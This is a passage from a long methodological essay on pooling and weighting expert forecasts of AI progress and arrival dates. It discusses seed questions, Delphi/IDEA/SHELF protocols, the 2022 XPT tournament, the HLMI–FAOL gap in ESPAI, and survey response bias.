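LEAP's questions are starting to resolve too. In April and May 2026, its median expert forecast that by the end of the year, the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The median superforecaster forecast 3.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. When the survey opened, the research organisation METR had measured the best system at 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

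LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040, as quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered. Victoria Bazir's summary of the results gives the panel's forecast for 2030 as 20%. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

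The forecast event happened in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, September 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). The 20% forecast for 2030 therefore gets a Brier score of 0.64. For 2040, an expert who said 81% gets 0.04, and one who said 30% gets 0.49.

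### From short-range accuracy to arrival dates

The Forecasting Research Institute says it is keen to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. It would be interesting to know when the forecasters who did best on these questions expect transformative AI to arrive, but there are several reasons not to give their answers most of the weight yet.

The questions are few, and their answers tend to be correlated. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament, for example, all depended largely on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they were independent, an analyst could multiply the probabilities in each column of the table, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If they amount to one test, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1 (the geometric mean of the four separate ratios). The right figure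 is somewhere in between, and it makes a large difference to the weights.

Correlation damages the classical model's calibration score even more, because the score assumes that the questions are independent. If a single cause decided all ten answers, a perfectly calibrated expert would find them all in the same interval. Even if that were one of the two middle intervals, the score would be only 0.001, and a cutoff of 0.05 would exclude the expert. Real AI questions are less correlated than this, but an analyst who treats them as independent will mistake one good or bad year for ten separate successes or failures.

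When most experts miss in the same direction, weighting them by track record favors those who leaned furthest the other way. On the 2022 questions, those would be the people who expected the fastest progress. Some of them presumably understood language models better than their colleagues, but others may always expect fast progress and would have scored badly in a slow period. The record so far comes almost entirely from fast years, so it isn't enough to tell these two groups apart.

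Performance weights also can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. In a study listed as "Spain" in Cooke's data, five experts answered ten seed questions, and all five forecast poorly. Weighting by performance meant choosing the least inaccurate of them, and the resulting pool's calibration score was still below 0.0001, as was the equally weighted pool's.

The biggest problem is the gap between benchmark progress and transformative effect. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in the economy. It gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as examples. Asking them more benchmark questions could not show which of them is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores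 about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The survey's two questions about the wider world came closest to testing views on AI's effects, and the median forecasts missed both by a wide margin. Revenue grew faster than expected and public concern grew more slowly, so if both count as measures of AI's impact, the forecasts were too low on one and too high on the other. A forecaster's record on FrontierMath would have been little help in predicting either.

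Some direct evidence suggests that forecasting skill doesn't automatically carry over from one kind of question to another. The superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that their advantage on those questions lasted several years. But they did worse than the domain experts at forecasting the 2022 AI benchmarks. Hanea and Nane mention studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another, though both tasks involve uncertainty about the same subject. They conclude that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the real ones.

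In the tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. This doesn't show whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions, because nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right. But it does mean that weighting participants by accuracy would hardly have changed the group's estimates. The same may be true of arrival dates. If so, the choice of weights would matter much less than the two-expert example suggests.

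For now, a sensible compromise is to move only part of the way from equal weights to score-based weights. If the early expert had done badly on AI seed questions, an analyst could divide half the total weight equally among the experts and the other half according to their scores. The chance of arrival within 5 years would then be 14%, compared with 26% under equal weights and 1.6% under the classical model without a cutoff. The half-and-half split is arbitrary, but both extremes require more confidence about transfer than the evidence supports.

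### A usable set of seed questions

A better set of questions could make the case for weighting stronger. It would need several features that the existing ones lack:

- **At least 15 questions, and preferably 20 or more.** Hanea and Nane recommend a minimum of 15 for most studies. With fewer than 20, even a perfectly calibrated expert can't get the top calibration score, because 5% of the questions is less than one question.
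- **Different causes behind the answers.** Alongside a few benchmarks, the set could ask about chip production, electricity use, robot sales, hiring, the price of a professional service and the time regulators take to approve an AI product. Some of these should be able to come out low in a year when AI research goes well.
- **Questions about the step from capability to effect.** For example, experts could predict what share of accountants' work will involve AI two years after a system passes a demanding accounting test. The analyst could add questions about how long past technologies took to spread, with a facilitator present so that nobody looks up the answers.
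- **5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.** LEAP's usual 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles can also produce a calibration score, but they don't test the tails, where an arrival forecast is most often needed.
- **The same information for everyone.** In the AI Digest survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was well below the eventual score before OpenAI announced its o3 model and somewhat above it afterwards. An analyst who compared people on either side of that announcement would be measuring when they answered.

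Suppose experts forecast when AI will reach each of 20 milestones, and after two years it has reached six. The analyst should score every expert's probability that each of the 20 would happen within two years. If the analyst scores only the six, the experts who gave early dates will look best, because the milestones that would count against them haven't happened yet. The same problem applies to the Millennium Prize question, because an early success settles the forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 all at once, while a failure by 2027 would have left those for 2030 and 2040 open.

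The rule for resolving a question also has to be exact. A Metaculus question from 2024 about when AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. LEAP's version accepts a solution reached with substantial help from AI. The same proof could therefore resolve one question years before the other, and a forecaster who correctly predicted when AI would find the proof could still lose points because of when it was published.

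ESPAI isn't well suited to weighting experts by performance. Its respondents answer different questions and spend little time on them, and Cooke and colleagues advise against using questionnaires mailed to large groups for this kind of work. LEAP is better suited, since the same people answer repeatedly and many of its questions resolve within a year or two. Its organisers could set the weights using one group of questions, publish them, and then test them on questions of a different kind that resolve later. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030 and will give a first indication of whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

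## Letting experts discuss and revise before pooling

Weights and averages leave each expert's forecast unchanged, even if the expert misread the question or lacks a fact that a colleague knows. Letting the experts talk first can fix both problems. In the card game described earlier, the players holding the jack and the queen each gave the third player a 50% chance of winning. If they had told each other their cards, both would have correctly said 100%.

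Misreadings are probably easier to fix than missing knowledge. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports the Great Barrier Reef study whose data were reanalysed in the previous section. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, observers would find per two-minute survey tow at one reef. One participant answered 60, then changed it to 0.6 after seeing the rest of the group's answers. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, that slip alone would have raised the average by about 6. Two of the 14 questions also proved ambiguous, although the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording.

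Written reasons can also expose a bad question when the ratings alone would not. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including risks to the welfare of AI systems, on a severity scale that had no category for harm to AI systems. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected confusion about how to apply the scale more than a view of how much the risk mattered.

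ESPAI's organisers can't hold a discussion among 2,778 people, but they could hold one with a dozen before sending out the survey and rewrite any question that the dozen read in different ways. That should catch misreadings such as treating the three blanks in a fixed-years question as separate periods.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Delphi is the oldest of the three main protocols. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* traces it to Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon at RAND in the 1950s. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, the experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats. The experts never talk directly, so they don't know whether an argument came from a famous professor or a graduate student.

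Delphi rounds traditionally continue until the experts agree, but agreement has no settled definition. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports thresholds from 51% to 80% of respondents. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi avoids the problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and then combining the experts' distributions mathematically.

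IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts look into the questions and give private estimates. The facilitator then shows everyone the group's anonymous answers and leads a discussion, asking people with especially high or low answers to explain them. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

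For each quantity, IDEA typically uses a four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Earlier experiments found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level. To make the answers comparable, the analyst stretches or shrinks every range to the same level, usually 80%. Suppose an expert's best guess is that transformative AI will arrive in 15 years, and she is 60% confident in a range of 5 to 40 years. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 2 to 48 years. At 50% confidence, the early end would fall a year in the past, and the analyst would have to cut it off at today.

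This question works better for estimates about starfish than for forecasts of arrival dates. It doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode, or how the remaining 20% is split between earlier and later dates, and it doesn't let experts give a probability that transformative AI never arrives. A panel on AI arrival could keep IDEA's two rounds but ask for quantiles and the probability of "never" instead.

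In SHELF, each expert first works alone with a facilitator to produce a distribution. The experts then meet, usually in person, compare their distributions and try to agree on one. If they can't, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would conclude from the group's views. An expert can therefore accept the group's distribution without giving up her own. The experts do the pooling themselves, and can give less influence to a forecast that its author couldn't defend. Soares and colleagues describe one use that resembles an arrival forecast, in which clinical experts looked at survival data from a short study of a cancer treatment and agreed on how many patients would survive for longer periods.

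### Evidence that revising helps

In the reef study, 58 of the 76 participants stayed for the second round, which followed ten days of discussion by email. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% of the time afterwards.

Averaging reduced error more than discussion did. Before discussion, the median error score was 0.042 for individuals and about 0.032 for group averages. Discussion lowered the groups' score to 0.027. Pooling all 58 people did no better than a typical group of five to nine, so a panel doesn't need to be large.

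In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested IDEA on yes-or-no questions. Five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, judged whether 25 published findings had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. They had about 15 minutes to read each claim and another 15 to discuss it, with facilitators who didn't know the answers. After discussion, the average Brier score fell by 0.03, and 20 of the 25 people improved. Of their 625 judgements, 250 stayed the same, 254 got better and 121 got worse, so about two-thirds of the changes were improvements, much as in the reef study.

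Neither study had a control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Some may also have come from the forecasts moving closer together, which can improve the average individual score even when nobody has learned anything. If five people give an event chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and then all move to 30% out of politeness, their average Brier score improves by 0.02 whether or not the event happens, but their pooled forecast is still 30%.

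The pooled answer matters more than the individual ones for an arrival forecast, but the evidence that discussion improves it is weaker. In the reef study, when participants' revisions changed a group's best guess, the new value was closer to the truth only about 52% of the time. Six of the eight groups still became more accurate overall, but the gains were small.

### Herding and dominant speakers

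The main danger is that experts give up good information to agree. The early expert from previous sections gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within 5 years, and the late expert gives it 1.4%. If the late expert defers to the early one and moves to 40%, the linear pool rises from 26% to 45% without any new evidence. The forecast also looks more trustworthy, because the experts now seem to agree.

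People may also defer to the wrong colleagues. When the reef participants recommended experts for the study, they named 85 men and 37 women. Yet among those who took part, the typical man's 80% ranges contained the true value 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the typical woman. Anonymous answers offer some protection against the influence of undeserved status. SHELF's meetings offer less, so their results depend more on how well the facilitator controls the discussion.

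Hemming, Walshe and colleagues found little sign of herding in their own study, where the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses. They argue that discussion is safer when its purpose is to clarify the question and look for contrary evidence, not to reach a consensus. That seems plausible, but an analyst doesn't have to rely on it, because publishing the first-round answers lets readers see how far the experts moved. The experts' written reasons may show why they moved.

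### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave forecasters much longer to persuade one another. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other global risks moved through four stages, working in teams to refine their forecasts and written explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

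One question asked when "advanced AI" would exist. This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another was the question about Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. These were the final median forecasts, along with the change in the standard deviation of each group's answers during the tournament:

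| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI: 50% date | 2060 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI: 5% and 95% dates | 2035 and 2120 | 2029 and 2100 |
| Change in spread | −38% | +35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Change in spread | −42% | +207% |

The superforecasters came to agree more with one another, but their forecast for advanced AI still ended up 14 years from the AI experts' forecast. The AI experts' forecasts became more spread out on both questions, but this is weak evidence that discussion drove them apart. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person's change of mind could account for much of either increase.

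Some participants later gave practical reasons why the two groups had not agreed. By the time superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments, they had been working for months and were losing motivation, and comment threads were a poor place to examine complicated assumptions. Strong team identities may also have made people stubborn. The tournament shows that a large disagreement can remain after a long discussion, but a few well-run conversations might have done more to reduce it.

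Months of discussion also didn't make the forecasts consistent. In a follow-up survey without teams or rewards, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median for 2100 was lower, at 3%, even though any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100. Since 78 superforecasters answered each question, some of them appear to have contradicted themselves. They also gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, under a demanding definition that required cheap AI to replace human labour fully or cause a comparably profound change.

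The tournament's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### IDEA applied to AI risk

Researchers at SaferAI used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) reports the results from nine cybersecurity experts.

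The experts saw benchmark tasks of varying difficulty. For each task, they imagined that it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and estimated how likely criminals with access to that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. They also estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make per year and the damage per successful attack. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and a confidence level. They discussed their main disagreements between the two rounds. This process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model.

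The researchers fitted distributions to the experts' answers and combined them in a simulation. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions and calculated the total damage. Over many runs, this produced an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' totals.

Using one expert's estimates at a time keeps that expert's assumptions together. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance each. Both expect one successful attack. Averaging the number of attacks and the chance of success separately gives 55 attacks with a 5.5% chance each, or about three successes, which neither expert expects. The same problem applies to LEAP's two-part AGI question.

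The experts disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the imagined AI became more capable. Arrival dates have no upper limit either, and they depend on systems more capable than today's, so a panel on AI arrival may well still disagree widely after discussion.

Language models can stand in for experts in such a panel at much lower cost. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave models the questions from an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, in which two human panels had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Simulated panels differed from one of the human panels by 5.0 points using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and by 12.8 points using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These figures measure agreement with people. The forecasts' accuracy can't be checked because nobody knows the true probabilities.

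### Choosing a pooling rule after discussion

Discussion removes much of the reason for extremizing (pushing a pooled probability further from 50%). In the earlier example, two experts with independent clues both say 80%, and squaring the odds gives the correct 94%. If they tell each other their clues first, both will say 94%, and squaring those odds would give 99.6%, which is far too confident.

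The analyst can sometimes tell whether experts shared evidence or deferred to one another. People who only compromise stay within the range of their original answers, so a move outside that range, like these two experts' move from 80% to 94%, suggests that they learned something. Groups can also talk themselves into extreme views, so the analyst should check the reasons the experts gave.

Discussion also weakens the case for averaging the experts' dates, which works best when their differences are mostly noise. Once the experts have cleared up misreadings and shared what they know, more of their remaining disagreement is likely to be about how AI will develop. An equally weighted linear pool of the second-round forecasts preserves that disagreement, so it is the safer default unless the experts have already agreed on a single curve, as in SHELF.

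## Whether disagreement reflects evidence, wording or who was asked

A linear pool preserves all of the experts' disagreement, which makes sense only if they disagree about AI. Suppose one expert's 50% date is 2035 and another's is 2080. They may interpret the evidence on AI progress differently, in which case both dates belong in the combined forecast. They may hold similar views but have converted them to dates carelessly, in which case the analyst should average out the errors. Or they may have had different milestones in mind, in which case no average of the two dates answers either question. The mix of early and late dates in a survey also depends on whom the organisers invited and who replied.

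### Choosing a rule without outcomes to test it

Analysts normally compare pooling rules on past outcomes, but they can't do that for arrival forecasts. For such cases, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that analysts should choose a rule based on a hypothesis about why the forecasts differ. They would use a linear pool if the differences reflect real uncertainty, and quantile averaging if they reflect noise.

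They illustrated the argument with four simulated models of an epidemic among 1,000 people. Two models assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wears off after about 26 weeks, and each used a different transmission rate. If immunity lasts, total infections over a year can't exceed 1,000. If it wears off, the epidemic either dies out after one wave or carries on and causes 1,500 to 2,000 infections. The linear pool had a hump in each of these ranges, but quantile averaging put its second hump between 1,000 and 1,500, an outcome that neither assumption makes likely. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

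How long immunity lasts hardly affects the number of infections in the worst week, because the peak comes before immunity wears off. The models' forecasts of this number therefore differed mainly because of their transmission rates, and quantile averaging did better on 54% of outcomes. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences were like sampling error, quantile averaging did better on 71%. So the best rule depended on the quantity being forecast, even though the models were the same.

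Howerton and colleagues add that an analyst may need one rule for combining forecasts within groups of similar forecasts and another across the groups. Suppose four experts give log-normal forecasts with a standard deviation of 1 in log years. Two think current methods are enough and have medians of 4 and 9 years. The other two think AI still needs a breakthrough and have medians of 30 and 67.5 years. If the differences within each pair are noise, the analyst can average the log years within the pairs, which gives medians of 6 and 45 years, and then pool the two results linearly. This gives a 22% chance of arrival within 5 years, compared with 23% from a linear pool of all four forecasts and 12% from averaging log years across all four. In this example, averaging within the pairs barely changes the chance of early arrival, but treating the dispute about breakthroughs as noise too nearly halves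 it.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

With weights *w*ᵢ, means *μ*ᵢ, standard deviations *σ*ᵢ and a pooled mean of *μ*, the variance of a linear pool splits into the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement:

*σ*² = Σ *w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)²

Suppose one expert's forecast has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5, and another's has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15. Their average variance is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. Each mean is 10 years from the pooled mean of 20, which adds 10² = 100 to the variance. The pooled variance is therefore 225, of which 56% is the experts' own uncertainty and 44% is disagreement between them.

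LEAP's overall split of 49% of the variance within experts and 51% between them comes from this formula. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, Murphy and colleagues report a pooled standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 53% of the variance within experts and 47% between them. Those parts correspond to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points. For 2025, the year of the survey, the pooled standard deviation was only 5.7 points and 65% of the variance was within experts, which gives standard deviations of about 4.6 points within experts and 3.4 between them. Disagreement between experts therefore grew faster than their own uncertainty as they looked further ahead. Different views about the speed of adoption would produce this pattern, because their effects build up over time.

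The formula doesn't work for an arrival date that might be "never", which has no variance. An analyst can instead split the uncertainty about whether AI arrives by a particular date. If the experts' probabilities are *p*ᵢ and their average is *p*, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ

The early and late experts from previous sections give arrival within 5 years a 50% and a 1.4% chance, respectively, and their disagreement accounts for 31% of the total variance. For arrival within 15 years, they give 86% and 14%, and disagreement accounts for 53%. The share due to disagreement therefore depends on the date asked about. ESPAI respondents' curves for FAOL by 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%, so nearly all of the variance there must come from disagreement.

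These figures measure how much experts disagree, but they don't show why. Different readings of the evidence, different readings of the question and careless answers all count as variance between experts.

### Why a range of medians is not a forecast range

Survey reports often show the range that contains the middle half of the experts' medians. For AI-assisted work hours in 2030, that range was 9% to 30%, so a quarter of experts gave a median of 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more. This doesn't imply that any expert sees a 50% chance of the true figure falling within the range, and Murphy and colleagues warn readers not to treat such ranges as confidence intervals.

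By coincidence, the typical expert's own quartiles were almost the same, at 9% and 28%. The pooled range of 7.3% to 34.6% includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. If all the distributions were bell curves and the experts were equally unsure, combining the widths of 19 and 21 points would give √(19² + 21²), or about 28 points. The actual width is 27.3 points.

Confusing the two ranges is a bigger problem when a survey asks only for a 50% date. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone adopted it. The median answer was 2033, the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. Each respondent also gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive after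 the year they named or never, so these answers don't show that the group was almost certain of AGI by 2045.

Forty-eight of them also gave a date by which they saw a 25% chance of arrival, and the median was 2030. A log-normal curve that reaches 25% in 2030 and 50% in 2033 doesn't reach 75% until about 2038, and leaves a 10% chance of arrival after 2046. If everyone had a curve of that width around their own median, the middle half of the pooled forecast would run from about 2030 to 2040, twice as wide as the range of medians. The 2040 end is a guess, because the survey didn't ask for dates at any probability above 50%.

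### HLMI and FAOL

The gap between ESPAI's two main milestones is the clearest case of a disagreement that wording produced. HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation, and both definitions tell respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%, as Grace and colleagues report them:

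| Survey round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If anything, FAOL should come first. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Workers also have to coordinate their tasks and take responsibility for the result, but coordinating is itself a task, and it's hard to see why automating it would take another 69 years.

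The organisers assigned people to questions at random, so differences in who answered can't explain the gap. The choice between asking for dates and asking for probabilities can't explain it either, because the gap appears in both formats. In Adamczewski's tables, the median chance of FAOL within 20 years is 2%, lower than the 4% at the 15th percentile of answers about HLMI. When people gave dates, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, longer than the 50 years at the 85th percentile for HLMI. Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI therefore made the typical forecast later than about 85% of the HLMI forecasts.

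Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. That instruction can't account for much of the gap. The pooled chance of HLMI is 50% by 2047, while the pooled chance of FAOL is only 20% by 2051. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance that some disaster prevents full automation before 2051.

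The second difference looks more important. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated. They then did the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. People asked about HLMI were not prompted this way, and "every task" is abstract enough that they may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones.

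Adamczewski recommends merging the two sets of answers with equal weight and reporting one result. He argues that readers will remember a single headline date whatever the researchers do, and that separate results let them choose the date that suits them. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for at least one milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only the date for FAOL. Seven articles are a small sample, but a reader who relied on them would rarely learn that the same survey also produced a date of 2116 for FAOL. Adamczewski also points out that earlier analyses already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two for HLMI, so it would be inconsistent to object to merging only here.

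The case against merging the HLMI and FAOL answers is that the result answers neither question and depends on how the two are weighted. The pooled probability of arrival by around 2050 is about 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. Weighting them equally gives 35%, while weighting by the number of respondents gives 41%. Merging also makes the experts look more divided than they are, because differences caused by the wording add to the spread. Adamczewski acknowledges this, and notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

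Printing both dates in the headline would be better, since the 69-year gap is one of the survey's most useful findings. A planner who sees only the merged median of 2073 can't tell that a small change to the question could have moved it by decades. If a single curve is unavoidable, the merged one is fairer than the HLMI curve alone.

### Who was invited and who replied

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In LEAP's first wave, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. The definition of these ties was broad and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited.

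Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches the invitation list on traits such as age, experience and affiliation. The share with ties to effective altruism fell to 12%, the share from top labs rose to 16%, and the overall results barely changed.

This is reassuring, but the groups may still disagree. Cutting a group's share from 28% to 14% moves an average by only 14% of the difference between that group and everyone else. If people with ties to effective altruism gave an event a probability 20 points higher than the others, the correction would lower the average by less than 3 points. Raking also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. If lab employees who expect AGI soon are more likely to reply than their colleagues, giving more weight to those who replied will make the bias worse.

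Reweighting can matter more in other surveys. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those on the invitation list. Correcting for experience and region changed the growth forecasts by a small to moderate amount. The changes to forecasts of the size of the labour force were moderate to large, but still small compared with the experts' uncertainty.

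In all three ESPAI rounds, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. The headline date therefore depends partly on where respondents studied, and it could move between rounds just because the mix of respondents changed. In 2023 the organisers invited authors from six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the added conferences had similar views to the rest. The wider invitation list is therefore unlikely to explain the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast.

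No correction can settle who should be surveyed. The AI safety leaders' median date for AGI was 2033. The median answers from LEAP's experts, who were asked a few months later, imply a date of about 2057 after including the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The definitions differ, but not in a way that obviously explains the gap. LEAP's definition requires AGI to beat very good professionals, while the leaders' definition also requires it to do physical jobs, which several leaders said made their dates later. Much of the gap probably comes from who was asked. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on AI safety, but people who work on AI safety may also have studied the question more closely. An analyst should give the leaders less weight if the first effect seems larger and more weight if the second does.

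### Forecasts that share sources

Experts may also agree because they have read the same things. Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two of the errors is *ρ*. The average of the forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Even if the correlation were only 0.1, ESPAI's 1,714 HLMI respondents would be worth about ten. The narrow band around ESPAI's curve makes no allowance for such shared errors.

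Some forecasts draw on others, as a review of timelines by Epoch AI shows. The review is now mainly of historical interest because its forecasts date from around 2022 or earlier. It covers five models and five forecasts based on judgement. One of the models is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing power transformative AI needs by comparing it with the brain and with evolution, and then projects when developers will be able to afford that much. Cotra's updated forecast, one of the five based on judgement, still uses this model, and Holden Karnofsky drew on several of the models for his. Counting all ten as separate evidence gives Cotra's model too much influence.

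Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool and the judgements with the geometric mean of odds. It used a linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions. If only one set of assumptions is right, the analyst should average the models' probabilities of arrival, weighting each by the probability that its assumptions are correct.

People can disagree about those weights as much as about the dates. Eight Epoch AI staff members gave biological anchors weights from 14% to 83%. The models' probabilities of arrival by 2050 ranged from 8% to 47%, and the highest came from biological anchors. The staff member who gave that model the least weight would have got a pooled probability of about 16% by 2050, and the one who gave it the most would have got about 41%. Epoch AI's pooled curve, which used the average weights, gave 27%.

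A linear pool also suits some of these models better than others. One of them, "semi-informative priors", deliberately leaves out most of what people know about AI and estimates the chance of success from how long researchers have been trying. More detailed evidence should revise that estimate, so averaging it with the one from biological anchors is a bit like averaging a patient's risk before and after a test result. It would be better to start with the probabilities from semi-informative priors and update them on the evidence used in biological anchors, although nobody has a precise way to do that.

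The models and judgements also predict different events, including human-level machines, a computer that can imitate a well-informed person under hostile questioning, and the emulation of a whole human brain. Epoch AI warns readers to treat its combined dates with extra caution for this reason.

### Surveys that could separate the causes

Organisers can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to versions of a question that differ in only one feature. ESPAI's questions about HLMI and FAOL differ in several ways, so the existing data can't show which difference matters. The next round could give one group the usual FAOL questions, a second the same questions with the instruction about disruption added, a third the FAOL question without the preceding questions about occupations, and a fourth the HLMI question with those occupation questions before it. If the fourth group's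 HLMI date moved close to the FAOL date, the occupation questions would explain the gap.

Afterwards, everybody could answer both questions and compare their answers. Someone who gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but only a 10% chance of FAOL by the same year could then explain the difference or correct it. Sometimes the only remedy is to drop a question, as LEAP's organisers did with one about AI in school lessons because many panelists had misread it.

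To measure noise, organisers can ask the same people the same question twice. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, but almost a year had passed, so any changes in the answers mix noise with real updates. A gap of two or three weeks would be better. If the experts' probabilities of arrival by 2040 had a variance of 400 in each round (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points) and a covariance of 300 between rounds, about three-quarters of the variance would be stable disagreement and one-quarter would be noise. Some people will remember and repeat their first answers, so this method probably underestimates the noise.

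Separating different kinds of real disagreement requires conditional questions. Suppose three experts forecast full automation by 2050:

| Expert | Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | Chance of automation if progress is rapid | Chance of automation otherwise | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% |
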